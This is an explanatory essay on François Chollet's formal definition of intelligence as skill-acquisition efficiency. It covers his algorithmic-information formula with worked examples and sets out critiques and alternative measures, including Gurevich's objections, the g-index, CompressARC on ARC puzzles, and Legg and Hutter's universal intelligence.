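# François Chollet's formal measure of intelligence in "On the Measure of Intelligence"

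## Why Chollet separated intelligence from skill

*On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), by François Chollet, is a paper on how to define intelligence precisely enough to measure it in machines and people. Artificial intelligence researchers had been scoring their systems on particular tasks, such as chess, Go or image recognition, and treating high scores as progress toward general intelligence. Chollet, then at Google, thought this measured the wrong thing and proposed scoring how well a system learns instead.

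Chollet defines a system's intelligence as "its skill-acquisition efficiency over a scope of tasks". This efficiency is relative to the knowledge the system starts with (its priors), the relevant information it receives while learning (its experience), and how far the task departs from what its priors and experience prepare it for (generalization difficulty). If two systems start with nearly the same knowledge and get the same amount of practice at tasks that were unknown beforehand, the one that ends up with more skill is more intelligent.

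The focus on tasks and the focus on learning both predate Chollet. He quotes the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, who in 1968 described the field as making machines do what would take intelligence in a human. John McCarthy, another pioneer, cared more about machines that could do tasks they had never seen and that nobody had prepared them for. Chollet sides with McCarthy, and mainly adds a way of accounting for how much the developers built in, how much the system saw, and how new the task was.

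### How developers buy skill

Developers can use built-in knowledge or training data to "buy" skill, as Chollet puts it, at any task they know in advance, so his measure accounts for both.

Chollet uses chess as an example of skill without general intelligence. In the 1970s, many researchers expected that a machine would need planning, memory and general reasoning to play chess well, because people do. Chollet accepts that people need these abilities, but skill at chess is evidence of general ability only in people. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, yet it was good only at chess and similar board games.

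Campbell, Hoane and Hsu (2001), in *Deep Blue*, describe where that skill came from. The machine lost to Kasparov 4–2 in 1996 and won the rematch 3.5–2.5. Between the matches the team more than doubled the number of chess chips, to 480, but it considered the machine's search good enough already and spent most of its time on the evaluation function, the part that puts a number on how promising a position is. That function went from about 6,400 features to over 8,000. Some of the new ones dealt with specific weaknesses that the team had noticed in the 1996 games and in test games against the grandmaster Joel Benjamin. So somebody did learn from the defeat, but it was the engineers. (Deep Blue also examined 126 million positions a second on average in its longer searches, and speed is neither knowledge nor data. Chollet mentions computing cost as something one could add to his definition, and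 leaves it out.)

Chollet illustrates the role of data with a hashtable, a simple lookup table. His version stores situations with the right action for each, and for a new situation it returns the action stored for the nearest old one. The table generalizes a little, to close neighbors. How far it generalizes depends only on its rule for what counts as near, so adding data doesn't make it generalize further. But developers who can generate unlimited data, as they can for a video game, can still keep raising its score by filling the table so densely that some stored case is always close enough.

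Chollet thought something like this was happening with real systems. OpenAI Five, a program for the video game Dota 2, trained on 45,000 years' worth of play and beat top human players. Once the public could play against it, players who were not champions found reliable ways to beat it within days. The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, publishes puzzle tests built on his ideas. Its paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes a more recent case, a loop in which a model generates puzzles like those in a test, solves them, checks the solutions and trains on the reasoning that worked, possibly over millions of puzzles. The foundation believes this has happened to its first two tests, whether or not anyone intended it.

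The hashtable example seems to be a sound proof that high skill does not guarantee an ability to adapt. For an actual system, the strength of a high score as evidence of generalization probably depends on how hard it is to cover the task with training data. For driving, Chollet cites work in which 30 million training examples were not enough for a network that imitated them. When such coverage is impractical, a high score is better evidence of generalization than it would be for a video game. Chollet also grants that skill is the right measure when the task is all one wants, as with a machine needed only to play chess.

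Chollet treats intelligence as a process and skill as its product. He argues that people confuse the two when they accuse critics of moving the goalposts by deciding, whenever a machine succeeds at a task, that the task did not require thinking after all. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays well must have learned it, using abilities that would be useful for many other things. A chess program may play the same moves without having learned the game this way. The intelligence was the programmers', and Chollet considers the finished program no more intelligent than the paper on which a mathematician writes a proof.

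### New to the system, or new to its developers as well

If skill is not enough, the obvious thing to test is generalization, the ability to handle situations that differ from earlier ones. Chollet distinguishes two kinds, based on who has met the earlier situations. System-centric generalization covers situations that the system itself has not met. Machine learning researchers usually mean this kind, which they test by training a classifier on some images and counting its errors on others. Developer-aware generalization covers situations that neither the system nor its developers have met.

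A classifier written by hand shows the difference. An engineer studies a set of sample images, the development set, and writes fixed rules that sort them correctly. Because the program has never trained on anything, every image is new to it by the system-centric standard, including the ones she studied, so sorting those correctly would count as generalization. The developer-aware standard in effect treats the engineer as part of the system, so only images outside the development set count as new.

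This is why Chollet did not think human IQ tests would work for machines. In the 1960s Thomas Evans wrote a program, ANALOGY, that solved geometric analogy problems like those in IQ tests. Evans could look at the problems, work out how to solve them and code the method. Adding more tasks doesn't help much either, if developers know all of them in advance. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026) later combined both requirements in *ARC Prize 2025*, where they wrote that the problems must be ones for which the system was "neither explicitly designed nor trained".

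Chollet also sets out a rough scale of generalization. The lowest level is no generalization, as in a tic-tac-toe program that has worked through every possible game and so faces no uncertainty. The next level, local generalization or robustness, is the ability to handle new examples of a familiar kind, as when a classifier trained on many photographs of cats and dogs sorts photographs it has not seen. Broad generalization, or flexibility, is the ability to handle a whole category of related tasks, including situations the system's makers could not have foreseen. His examples are a car that can drive itself anywhere and a robot that can walk into a stranger's kitchen and make coffee. Extreme generalization is the ability to take on entirely new tasks that share only abstract features with earlier ones. In 2019 he credited only humans, and possibly some other intelligent species, with this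 ability.

At that time he thought even the most advanced AI systems arguably fell short of broad generalization. In the third edition of his textbook *Deep Learning with Python*, published in 2025, he wrote that the field was moving toward it. He also wrote that OpenAI's o3 model had shown the first signs of real fluid intelligence, the ability to reason about unfamiliar problems.

The boundaries are loose because they depend largely on what counts as a single task or a related one. Researchers still find the scale useful for describing what a test covers. For instance, *Knowledge transfer between simple discrete worlds* (2026) puts three of its test levels under local generalization and describes a fourth as a small step toward broad generalization.

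### Tasks, systems and skill programs

To turn the scale into a measurement, Chollet sets up a formal model consisting of a task and an intelligent system, or learner. The task produces situations, scores each response and returns feedback. The learner writes what Chollet calls a skill program, and this program, rather than the learner itself, responds to the situations.

Training proceeds in rounds:

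1. The task produces a situation.
2. The system, without having seen it, writes a skill program.
3. The program responds to the situation.
4. The task scores the response and returns feedback, which may be complete, partial, delayed or empty.
5. The system and the task both update themselves, and the next round starts.

When training ends, the system generates a final skill program. In the evaluation phase, that program responds to a new series of situations, and the system no longer revises it based on feedback. Skill is the program's average total score over all possible evaluations. It is therefore a property of the program, while intelligence is a property of the system that generated it. For a game-playing neural network, the training algorithm would be the system and the trained network would be the skill program.

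Suppose a cook is learning to make pancakes and has to write everything she knows on a recipe card, which a helper follows exactly. Each morning the cook writes a card, the helper uses it on the stove at home, and the cook tastes the result and revises the card. For the evaluation, the helper takes the last card to several unfamiliar kitchens while the cook stays behind. The cook is the intelligent system, the card is the skill program, and each kitchen is a situation.

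A recipe card that reads "setting 6, two minutes a side" may work perfectly on the cook's own stove and be useless over a gas flame. "Turn when the bubbles burst" should work on more stoves. Like the card, a frozen program can adjust to circumstances within its task, as long as the adjustment is already written into it. But the evaluation score doesn't show how the cook got her card. She may have worked it out over three breakfasts, copied it from her grandmother, or made ten thousand pancakes on every make of stove. The pancakes would taste the same in each case. Because prior knowledge or extensive practice can produce the same skill, Chollet's measure has to account for both.

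Chollet would count a school exam as further training with blank feedback, rather than as the evaluation phase, because a pupil keeps thinking during the exam and may learn something from one question that helps with the next. In the model, the system starts each task with only its built-in priors. He describes this as a simplification that one could drop to cover lifelong learning.

Not everyone defines intelligence as Chollet does, as efficiency at learning new skills. *On the Definition of Intelligence* (2025) counts a frozen language model as intelligent in any domain where it reliably gives correct answers, and treats speed of learning as a separate dimension.

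### Measuring information by the length of programs

Prior knowledge and experience are different things, so comparing them requires a common unit. Chollet takes one from algorithmic information theory, a branch of computer science dating from the 1960s that measures information by the length of computer programs.

The algorithmic complexity of a string s, written H(s), is the length of the shortest program that outputs s on a fixed general-purpose computer. A 1,000-letter string that repeats "ab" has a very small H(s), because a program only needs an instruction to print "ab" 500 times. If the 1,000 letters are drawn at random, almost certainly no program can be much shorter than one that contains the whole string, so H(s) is about as large as the string itself.

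Relative algorithmic complexity, H(a|b), is the length of the shortest program that outputs a when given b as free input. It is small when b already contains most of the information needed to produce a. Let b be a random string of 1,000 letters, and let a be the same letters in reverse order. On its own, a is as complex as b, but a short program can produce a by reversing b, so H(a|b) is close to zero. If b were an unrelated random string, H(a|b) would stay near the full 1,000 letters.

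Programs, a learner's starting state and the data it receives are all strings too. If the card that works in strange kitchens differs from the home card by one line, its complexity relative to the home card is low. The same comparison can measure how much of a solution the system started with and how much it gained in training. Changing the computer changes H, the algorithmic complexity, by at most a fixed amount, roughly the length of a program that translates between the two machines. No program can calculate H exactly for every string, but ordinary file compression gives an upper limit.

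### What the definition is for

Chollet wanted a definition that researchers could use to direct their work toward flexible systems and to design new tests. He says he does not regard it as the "one true" definition and was not looking for consensus.

He also ties every measurement to a scope, meaning a set of tasks and the value one places on each. In his view, there is no intelligence in general to measure, and the choice of scope is subjective. He chooses the tasks that matter to humans. He supports this view partly with an analogy to physical fitness. A fit person can run, swim and climb, and results across such tests would correlate, but the correlation would not show that the human body is suited to every environment in the universe, since it could not survive long on Venus.

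He thinks that human thought is specialized in the same way. People are good at finding a short route through a small set of points on a map, but when asked for the longest route, they do worse than one of the simplest rules a computer could follow. Chollet also cites the No Free Lunch theorem, according to which all optimization methods perform equally well when averaged over every possible problem. This seems to be weaker support than the observed limits of human thinking because, as he notes, the problems that come up in our universe are far from an even sample of all possible ones.

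Once the scope of tasks is fixed, Chollet allows a comparison between two systems only if both can learn the tasks in it. He also recommends that they start from similar priors, so tests of human-like intelligence should be built around knowledge that people have at birth or very soon after. He would consider the paper a success if it drew some researchers away from trying to beat humans at tests of skill.

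## The formula, term by term

Chollet builds every term of his formula from the lengths of programs, using the same few strings throughout. Sol is the shortest program that reaches a chosen skill threshold, θ, in the evaluation situations. Train is the shortest program that performs optimally in the training situations. IS0 is the intelligent system at the start of training, before it has received any data. Train depends on the curriculum, which is the sequence of situations, responses and feedback the system goes through.

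Chollet divides each quantity by H(Sol), the algorithmic complexity of the solution, so the results are fractions of that complexity rather than numbers of bits. He also fixes one computer and ignores additive constants. Gurevich (2024), in *On a measure of intelligence*, argues that this is not safe with ratios like these.

### Generalization difficulty

Generalization difficulty, GD, is the share of the solution that is still missing for someone who has only the shortest program that fits the training:

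GD = H(Sol|Train) / H(Sol)

Suppose the task is to sort lists of numbers of any length, but the training lists contain only two numbers each. The shortest program that sorts them all compares the two numbers and swaps them if they are in the wrong order. A general sorting program can reuse that comparison, but it also needs instructions for repeating it along a list, and Train does not contain them. GD is roughly the length of those extra instructions divided by the length of the general program. With enough training lists of many different lengths, the shortest program that fits would probably be the general one, and GD would be zero.

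Train has to be the shortest program that fits the training situations perfectly. A longer program could fit them just as well while containing a copy of Sol that it never runs. If that program counted as Train, GD would be zero for every task.

Chollet's text describes GD as the fraction of Sol's complexity that Train explains, but his formula gives the fraction that Train leaves unexplained. If Train and Sol are the same program, the formula gives 0. He almost certainly meant the formula, since generalizing is easy when training already provides the solution. Later users also read it this way. *On (Emergent) Systematic Generalisation and Compositionality in Visual Referential Games* (2020) treats GD as a measure of how much the best behavior at evaluation differs from the best behavior in training. Alspector (2021), in *Representation Edit Distance as a Measure of Novelty*, adapts Chollet's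 formula to agents that face new situations and treats GD as the amount of editing needed to turn the training program into the evaluation program.

So far the formula ignores whatever the developers put into the system. Chollet therefore adds the initial system as a second free input:

developer-aware GD = H(Sol|Train, IS0) / H(Sol)

If the developers of the sorting system had built in a routine for repeating any operation along a list, plain GD would stay the same, because neither the training lists nor the solution would have changed. Developer-aware GD would fall almost to zero, because Train and the routine together contain nearly everything in Sol. Developer-aware GD builds in Chollet's requirement that situations be new to the developers as well as to the system, and he uses this version in the final measure. Apart from additive constants, developer-aware GD is never larger than plain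 GD, because extra input can't make Sol harder to write.

### Priors and experience

Priors, P, are the share of the solution already in the system before training:

P = [H(Sol) − H(Sol|IS0)] / H(Sol)

The numerator is how many bits shorter the description of Sol becomes when the initial system is available. *Lecture notes on descriptional complexity and randomness* (2021) uses the same subtraction to define, in general, how much information one string holds about another. P is 0 if the initial system doesn't help with the solution and 1 if it already contains the solution. Only relevant knowledge counts, so a library of chess openings would add nothing to P on the sorting task.

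Experience, E, needs more care because the system changes as it learns. At step t the system is in a state IS_t and receives some data, consisting of a situation, its own response and the feedback. The experience from that step is the drop in the number of missing bits that the data make possible:

experience at step t = H(Sol|IS_t) − H(Sol|IS_t, data_t)

E is the sum of these drops over all the steps of training, divided by H(Sol).

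Each drop measures how much a perfect learner could have learned from the data, whether or not the actual system learned it. Noise adds nothing to E because data unrelated to the solution do not change the number of missing bits. Repeating an example also adds nothing if the system retained all its relevant information the first time. If it retained only half, the other half adds to E again each time the example is shown, until the system retains it. Information the system forgets also adds to E again when the system has to relearn it.

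Alspector gives an example of each kind of learner. Neural networks trained by backpropagation, the standard method of adjusting a network's connections in small steps, may need to see the same information several times to get its full benefit. A drug company that already had vaccine technology would ideally need to see the molecular shape of a new coronavirus variant only once to learn how to make a vaccine against it.

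So E differs from a count of training examples, since two systems can go through identical data and end up with different amounts of experience. Unlike P and GD, which lie between 0 and 1, E has no upper limit, because a slow enough learner can keep needing the same bits indefinitely.

### The whole measure

For one task and one curriculum, the core of the measure is

developer-aware GD / (P + E)

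Chollet describes P + E as the system's total exposure to information about the problem. The ratio is high if the solution differs greatly from what the system's training and built-in knowledge would suggest, and the system still reached it with little information.

A system may meet the same task through many different curricula, since the task can generate situations at random and the system's own responses can affect what comes next. GD and E may differ from one curriculum to another. Chollet weights the ratio for each curriculum by the probability of that curriculum, and adds up only the curricula after which the system reaches the threshold. He then multiplies the sum by the threshold and by ω, the value one places on reaching it, and averages over the tasks in the scope:

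intelligence = average over tasks of [ω × θ × sum over successful curricula of (probability × developer-aware GD / (P + E))]

Leaving out the failed curricula lowers the scores of unreliable learners. Suppose a learner has a ratio of 0.30 whenever it succeeds, but has only an 80% chance of getting a curriculum from which it succeeds. Its sum is 0.24, which is lower than the 0.25 scored by a learner that always succeeds with a ratio of 0.25.

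The value ω brings the subjective choice of scope into the formula. Chollet requires it to be zero or positive, and not to fall as skill rises. Two researchers who choose different values for ω could rank the same two systems in opposite orders without either making a mistake. The final number therefore probably means little on its own, but it is useful for comparing systems over the same scope with the same values for ω.

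Chollet gives the measure in two versions. In the sufficient case, θ is a fixed bar for each task, and a system gets no extra credit for skill above it. This suits tasks that one either solves or doesn't. In the optimal case, the best skill the system can reach replaces the fixed bar, and a curriculum counts as successful if it brings the system to that level. A system with a low ceiling then scores lower through the skill and value factors, even if it reaches its ceiling every time. This version complicates Sol, which now means the shortest program that performs at that system's own best level, so two systems with different ceilings may have different Sols for the same task.

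### A worked example

In an invented task, Sol is 100 bits long and, to keep the arithmetic simple, each bit is a separate piece of knowledge. The initial system contains 40 of the bits, so P is 0.4. Train contains 50, so plain GD is 0.5. The system already had 20 of those 50, so Train and the initial system together cover 70 bits, and developer-aware GD is 0.3.

| Learner | P | E | Developer-aware GD | Ratio |
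|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absorbs the missing 60 bits at once | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.30 |
| Keeps 30 of the 60, then has to see the other 30 again | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.23 |
| Starts with the whole solution | 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The slower learner in the table has an E of 0.9 because the first showing counts for all 60 missing bits, even though the learner keeps only 30 of them, and the second counts for another 30. This learner ends with the same program as the fast learner, so it has the same skill. The system that starts with the solution also has the same skill, but nothing is ever missing for it, so its developer-aware GD and its score are both zero.

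The training data can supply all 60 missing bits, even though Train and the initial system together still lack 30, because data can contain more than the shortest program that fits them. The cook who was learning to make pancakes saw the bubbles burst every morning. If the shortest card that works on her own stove is "setting 6, two minutes a side," it leaves out the bubbles, and someone who had only that card would never learn about them. The cook can still write the better card because she remembers the bubbles. Under this formula, a learner gets credit for generalizing when it uses evidence that the shortest fitting program leaves out.

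### What dividing by P + E penalizes

The fast learner's P and E add up to exactly 1. This is the lowest possible total for any deterministic learner that ends up holding Sol, if one ignores additive constants. Chollet does not state this bound, but it follows from his definitions:

1. The next state of a deterministic learner follows from its current state and the new data. Anyone who has IS_t and data_t can therefore work out IS_(t+1) by running the learner.
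2. It follows that Sol is at least as far from the new state as it was from the old state and the data together: H(Sol|IS_(t+1)) ≥ H(Sol|IS_t, data_t). The reason is the triangle inequality for program lengths, which *Lecture notes on descriptional complexity and randomness* proves. Going from one string to another by way of a third is never shorter than the direct route, except by a constant.
3. The experience at each step is then at least H(Sol|IS_t) − H(Sol|IS_(t+1)), the number of missing bits that the learner actually gained.
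4. When one adds up these gains, all the states in between cancel out. What remains is H(Sol|IS0) minus the number of bits still missing at the end, which is zero for a learner that holds Sol.
5. Dividing by H(Sol) gives E ≥ H(Sol|IS0) / H(Sol). The right-hand side is 1 − P, so P + E ≥ 1.

Every bit of the solution was either there at the start or came in with the data. Random guessing is unlikely to add much. *Algorithmic Statistics*, a paper on the information in individual strings, shows that the chance of gaining d bits of information about something by random processing is at most about 1 in 2^d, or roughly one in a billion for 30 bits. A bigger limitation is that the argument ignores an additive constant at every step. These constants matter little when training is short and Sol is long, but over millions of steps they could add up to more than the length of Sol, and the bound would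 then guarantee nothing.

For a perfectly efficient learner, meaning one with P + E equal to 1, the ratio equals developer-aware GD. Among such learners, the denominator does not penalize built-in knowledge, because each bit that the developers leave out of P must be made up in E. Priors can then lower the score only by lowering developer-aware GD.

In the invented task, the effect of removing built-in bits depends on whether Train also contains them. Suppose the developers remove from the fast learner the 20 built-in bits that Train also contains. P falls to 0.2 and E rises to 0.8, but developer-aware GD stays at 0.3 because Train still covers the removed bits, so the ratio is still 0.30. If they remove the other 20 built-in bits instead, Train and the initial system together cover only 50 bits, developer-aware GD rises to 0.5, and the ratio rises to 0.50. Building in knowledge therefore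 lowers the ratio only if the training would not have suggested that knowledge.

Slow learners can even score higher with more priors, because they have less to learn inefficiently. With the original 40 built-in bits, a learner that has to see every missing bit twice has an E of 1.2 and a ratio of 0.3/1.6, or about 0.19. Without the 20 bits that Train also contains, its E is 1.6 and its ratio is 0.3/1.8, or about 0.17. This seems to conflict with what Chollet wanted from the measure, though his advice to compare only systems with similar priors would mostly keep this from mattering.

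The bound can fail if the learner finds a different program that also reaches the threshold, because P and E measure information only about the shortest such program. Suppose a learner with the same 40 built-in bits gains only 20 more bits of Sol, then finds another program that reaches the threshold. Its P + E is 0.6 and its ratio is 0.50, higher than any deterministic learner that ends up with Sol could achieve with a developer-aware GD of 0.3.

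### What the formula leaves out

The formula measures only how efficiently a system uses information. Chollet deliberately left out computation, time, energy and risk. A system's score stays the same if it compares a trillion candidate programs before each answer, or takes a year where another system takes a minute. Searching a thousand pages of noise for one useful line doesn't lower the score either, because the noise adds nothing to E. If a learner driver finds out about icy roads by crashing, the formula treats the crash as data like any other.

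Of the things the formula omits, computation probably matters most for current AI systems. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of work on the ARC puzzle tests, found that systems with similar accuracy differed in efficiency by a factor of more than a thousand. The survey takes this as support for Chollet's framework. But the finding comes from comparing performance with cost, which does not appear in Chollet's formula. It supports the broader idea of measuring efficiency as well as accuracy, and provides little evidence about whether GD, P and E are the right way to do so.

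Researchers have tried to include some of the missing quantities, though not by extending this formula. *Watts-Per-Intelligence* (2025) deals with energy but starts from an older measure by Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter. Their measure adds up an agent's performance over all computable environments, giving more weight to simpler ones, and has no separate terms for priors or experience.

*ARC-AGI-3* lists data, time, computation and risk as resources that an intelligent system should economize on, and combines them into one quantity, the number of actions a system takes to solve an unfamiliar environment. Fewer actions mean less data and fewer chances to lose a game or waste progress. The count measures computation less well, because it excludes reasoning steps and tool calls inside the system, and a system can do any number of these between actions.

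## Objections to the formula and the replies

### The choice of programming language

Changing the programming language changes H by at most a constant, but Gurevich points out that a constant that is harmless in a length can still greatly change a ratio of lengths. Suppose a task's solution takes 100 bits, and someone who already has the training program needs only 1 more bit, so the generalization difficulty is 1/100. In another language where every program is a million bits longer, the same task has a generalization difficulty of 1,000,001/1,000,100, which is almost 1.

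The constant can be as large as one likes. Gurevich imagines tossing a coin N times and writing down the results. In an ordinary language, the shortest program that prints this string is almost certainly about N bits long. If the language is then given a short command that prints exactly this string, H falls to a few bits. If the string were the solution to a task, the command would work like built-in knowledge, but the formula would not count it among any system's priors.

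The problem gets worse in the full measure. When one divides developer-aware GD by P + E, the H(Sol) under each term cancels. What remains is the number of bits that Train and the initial system still lack, divided by the number of relevant bits that the system started with or received. P and E come from subtractions, so the extra million bits drop out of them, but they stay in the numerator. For the invented task with the 100-bit solution, the ratios change as follows:

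| Learner | Original language | A million extra bits per program |
|---|---|---|
| Absorbs the missing 60 bits at once | 0.30 | 10,000.3 |
| Has to see 30 of the 60 again | 0.23 | 7,692.5 |
| Starts with the whole solution | 0 | 10,000 |

The system that starts with the whole solution now scores higher than the slow learner, although Chollet designed the measure to give such a system no credit.

The obvious reply is to fix one language, with as little built into it as possible. Gurevich accepts this in principle. Nobody would choose a language with a million bits of padding, and for long solutions the differences between sensible languages would probably be small compared with the total. The differences could still matter for short solutions, such as the rule of a small grid puzzle. For example, a puzzle about rotating a grid has a much shorter solution in a language with a rotation command.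 So fixing the language makes the score well defined, but it adds another choice to the ones Chollet already leaves open, such as the scope.

Choosing one language also doesn't make H computable. Gurevich notes that no program can even estimate H to within a fixed error for every string. If one could, subtracting the error from its estimate would give a guaranteed minimum for the H of any string. A short program could search for a string whose guaranteed minimum was a billion bits and print it, but that program would itself be a description of the string much shorter than a billion bits. File compression gives upper limits on H, but upper limits on both the numerator and denominator of a fraction do not limit the fraction.

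Choi (2026), in *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence*, avoids this problem by looking at how a ratio grows. The ratio is the logarithm of the number of independent outputs a system can produce, divided by the length of the system's description. A multiplication table has to get longer to cover larger numbers, so its ratio shrinks toward zero, while the written method for long multiplication stays the same length, so its ratio grows without limit. Showing this doesn't require calculating any complexity exactly, and a fixed constant doesn't change the result. Chollet's ratio can't use this approach directly, because it concerns one task with a solution of fixed length. Choi's measure also leaves out how a system acquired its abilities, so in Chollet's terms it rates skill programs rather than the systems that produce them.

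Gurevich finally objects that Chollet proves no theorems with his definitions, which makes the formalism look decorative. Gurevich does like the underlying idea of skill-acquisition efficiency. He suggests that Chollet can use algorithmic information theory as motivation and inspiration, as he thinks other authors typically do. Chollet holds a similar view, since he treats his definition as a guide.

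### The g-index as a computable stand-in

If the formula is a guide, one should be able to replace its terms with things one can measure. Venkatasubramanian, Kar and colleagues (2021), in *Towards A Measure of General Machine Intelligence*, tried this with a score called the g-index. Each task is an instruction in English, such as to search Google and save the results to a file. The system writes a program that connects ready-made blocks. Each program is a graph, so two programs can be compared by finding the largest structure they share. This gives a distance from 0, for identical programs, to 1, for programs with nothing in common.

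| Chollet's term | Stand-in in the g-index |
|---|---|
| Skill | Closeness of the system's program to a reference program |
| Generalization difficulty | Distance from the reference program to the nearest training program, put through an exponential function |
| Experience | Logarithm of the computation used in training, with a separate penalty for the number of examples |
| Priors | A constant |

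They tested three sizes of the language model GPT-2 and one version of GPT-Neo, after further training on 640 to 10,240 examples from 16 kinds of task. The smallest GPT-2 got the highest g-index, 7,903, with a performance of 0.697 out of 1. A GPT-2 more than four times as large had the best performance, 0.708, but it used twice as many examples and about 46 times as much computation, and its g-index was 6,390. So the g-index meets one of its designers' aims, that the most skilled system shouldn't automatically come first.

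However, the g-index's stand-ins measure rather different things from Chollet's original terms. His experience term counts relevant information and leaves out computation, while the g-index counts computation. The generalization term has a bigger problem. It is e raised to 10 times the distance between the test task and a training task, and the g-index adds it up separately for every kind of task in the training set. The test tasks were on average only 0.09 away from the nearest training example, which contributes about 2.5, while an unrelated kind of training task at a distance of 0.9 contributes about 8,100. A test task that nearly copies a training example therefore gets almost all its credit for generalization from being unlike the other training examples. If only the nearest examples counted, even perfect performance on these tests would have scored below 100.

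Venkatasubramanian and colleagues chose the constants by hand, based on trends in their experiments. These constants give performance far more weight than computation. Using 70 times as much computation lowers the score by only about 15%, as does a drop of about 0.03 in performance on every task. Chollet's formula has no exponentials, so the constants can't be derived from it.

The g-index's most serious limitation is probably its treatment of priors. All four models had trained on large amounts of text, but the index gives their priors the same negligible value. Venkatasubramanian and colleagues acknowledge they don't know how to compare a pretrained model fairly with one trained from scratch. They suggest estimating the weight of a prior by scoring a system with and without it. They also ask whether human priors, which took thousands of years to develop, should have an infinite weight.

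The g-index is weak support for the idea that the formula can guide measurement. It shows that a formula of roughly the same form can be calculated, but the term meant to account for built-in knowledge, or priors, could not be measured. Chollet's advice to compare only systems with similar priors avoids having to quantify them.

### Whether the shortest program generalizes

Chollet's definition of generalization difficulty relies on the simplest explanation of past data often not being the best guide to new data. This conflicts with Occam's razor, a principle many researchers accept. In Chollet's view, preparing for an uncertain future takes extra code, which Train lacks because training did not require it.

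Chollet gives an example with labeled points on a line. The training points are −0.75, labeled False, and 0.15, labeled True. One of the shortest programs that fit them answers True whenever x is greater than 0. This program mislabels a new point at −0.1, whose correct label is True. A longer program that stores both training points and copies the label of the nearer one gets it right, because −0.1 is closer to 0.15 than to −0.75.

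The example shows that the shortest program can fail, but not that it usually does. Any dividing line between the two training points fits them equally well, and the program with a line at 0 is short only because 0 is easy to write. If the correct label at −0.1 had been False, the short program would have been right and the longer one wrong. The longer program also assumes that nearby points tend to have the same label.

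Part of Chollet's claim is true by definition. When the shortest program succeeds, the task does not count as involving generalization, so such successes can't refute the formula. Oddly, this means a learner that discovers the general sorting program from varied training lists scores zero, however hard the program was to find. Chollet could reply that the difficulty lies in the search, which the formula leaves out.

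Liao and Gu (2025), in *ARC-AGI Without Pretraining*, applied Occam's razor to Chollet's own puzzles with considerable success. In each ARC puzzle, a solver sees a few pairs of colored grids, works out the rule that turns one into the other, and applies it to a new grid. Their system, CompressARC, is a neural network with 76,000 adjustable weights and no pretraining. It starts from scratch on each puzzle and takes about 20 minutes. It solved 20% of the public evaluation puzzles in the first version of ARC.

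CompressARC is based on the idea of finding the shortest program that prints the whole puzzle, including the missing answer grid. The program can print anything in that grid, and what it prints there is the guess. Searching through all programs would take far too long, so Liao and Gu use a network that turns random numbers into a complete puzzle. They adjust the network and the distribution of the random numbers in small steps to reduce the total number of bits needed to specify the random numbers and to correct the network's errors on the known grids.

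In one puzzle, the solver has to color boxes according to which side of the grid they are on. After training, nearly all the information left in CompressARC's random numbers described where the dividing lines ran and which color went with which direction. A person might state the rule in much the same way. But this run was lucky. In some repeats, the network lost a necessary piece of information and then typically failed to find the answer.

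CompressARC compresses more than Train does. It has to reproduce the demonstration inputs and the test input as well as the right responses to the demonstrations. A system in Chollet's model would not see the test input before finishing its skill program. *MADIL* (2025) describes an ARC solver that is closer to Train because it minimizes description length over the demonstrations alone, though that length still includes the input grids. In the pancake example, the cook's shortest recipe card left out the bubbles. A program that had to reproduce everything she saw would have to include them, and the shortest such program might well use the connection between the bubbles and the right moment to turn the pancake.

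CompressARC also doesn't literally find short programs. The sum it minimizes leaves out the network's weights, which would take 76,000 bits even at one bit each. Storing seven of the largest possible ARC grids without compression would take only about 21,000 bits.

Much of the success of Liao and Gu's method probably comes from the design of its network. They built in the assumption that a puzzle is equally likely with its colors swapped, its examples reordered, or its grids rotated or flipped. They also added operations such as shifting a pattern by one cell, and used the ARC training puzzles to help decide what to build in. In Chollet's terms, these built-in assumptions and operations are priors. A standard image network trained only on each puzzle's demonstrations solved 0.75% of the evaluation puzzles. That network lacked both the special design and the compression method, so the comparison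 doesn't show how much each contributed.

CompressARC is good evidence that compression can produce generalization from a few examples when the built-in assumptions suit the task. It is much weaker evidence against Chollet's claim, which concerns the shortest program for past behavior, not the shortest description of all the available data. Chollet also wrote that generalizing means reinterpreting a task when new data arrive, and CompressARC does this by including the test input. He and his colleagues called its generalization "remarkable" and gave the work third place among the competition's papers.

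### Whether learning efficiency is the right thing to measure

Even a perfectly computable formula could measure the wrong thing. The main formal alternative is Legg and Hutter's measure from 2007, known as universal intelligence:

universal intelligence = sum over all computable environments of [2^(−K) × expected total reward]

Here K is the length of the shortest program that describes the environment. Each extra bit halves the weight, so an environment that takes 20 bits to describe counts about a thousandth as much as one that takes 10. This measure isn't computable either, but it is less affected by Gurevich's padded language. Adding a million bits to every program would shrink all the weights by the same factor and leave the ranking of agents unchanged. A language with a special command for one environment could still change the ranking.

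Chollet rejects a single absolute scale of intelligence and limits his measure to a human scope. He accepts that intelligence very different from ours could exist and have value, but he thinks that at present we can meaningfully approach only tasks relevant to humans. This seems right in practice, since nobody can test an agent in every computable environment. It is less convincing as a reason to think that a broader scale would be meaningless.

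Chollet's measure and Legg and Hutter's also treat built-in knowledge differently. Choi interprets Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence as the capacity to supply or adapt a suitable method for each environment. An agent can supply a method that its developers built in, and it gets full credit for this under Legg and Hutter's measure. This is not a problem for predicting how well an agent will perform, but Chollet's approach is more useful for learning how it will cope with tasks its developers did not foresee.

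Chen (2026), in *On the universal definition of intelligence*, looks for a definition that allows fair comparisons between humans and AI, and finds learning efficiency unsatisfactory. Chen prefers to define intelligence as the ability to predict the future and benefit from the predictions. Several of Chen's objections apply to learning speed in general but not to Chollet's formula:

- Chen attributes to Chollet an assumption of unlimited data and computing power. The formula divides by experience, so it does not treat data as free. It does treat computation as free, so the objection is half right.
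- AI systems can memorize hundreds of thousands of data points in a short time, which Chen says would make them far more intelligent than people. Chollet's formula gives no credit for learning quickly in terms of time.
- Chen says that defining intelligence as learning efficiency presupposes a constant rate of learning. Chollet's formula adds up the information received over the whole of training, so the rate can vary.

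In the example behind the last objection, Chen describes one student who learns quickly until she has mastered 90% of a subject and then slows down, and another who starts slowly but is faster from that point on. Under Chollet's formula, a low skill threshold would favor the quick starter, while a high one might favor the other student. Chollet allows the threshold to be subjective, so he would probably accept this, but it still makes it harder to say which student is more intelligent overall.

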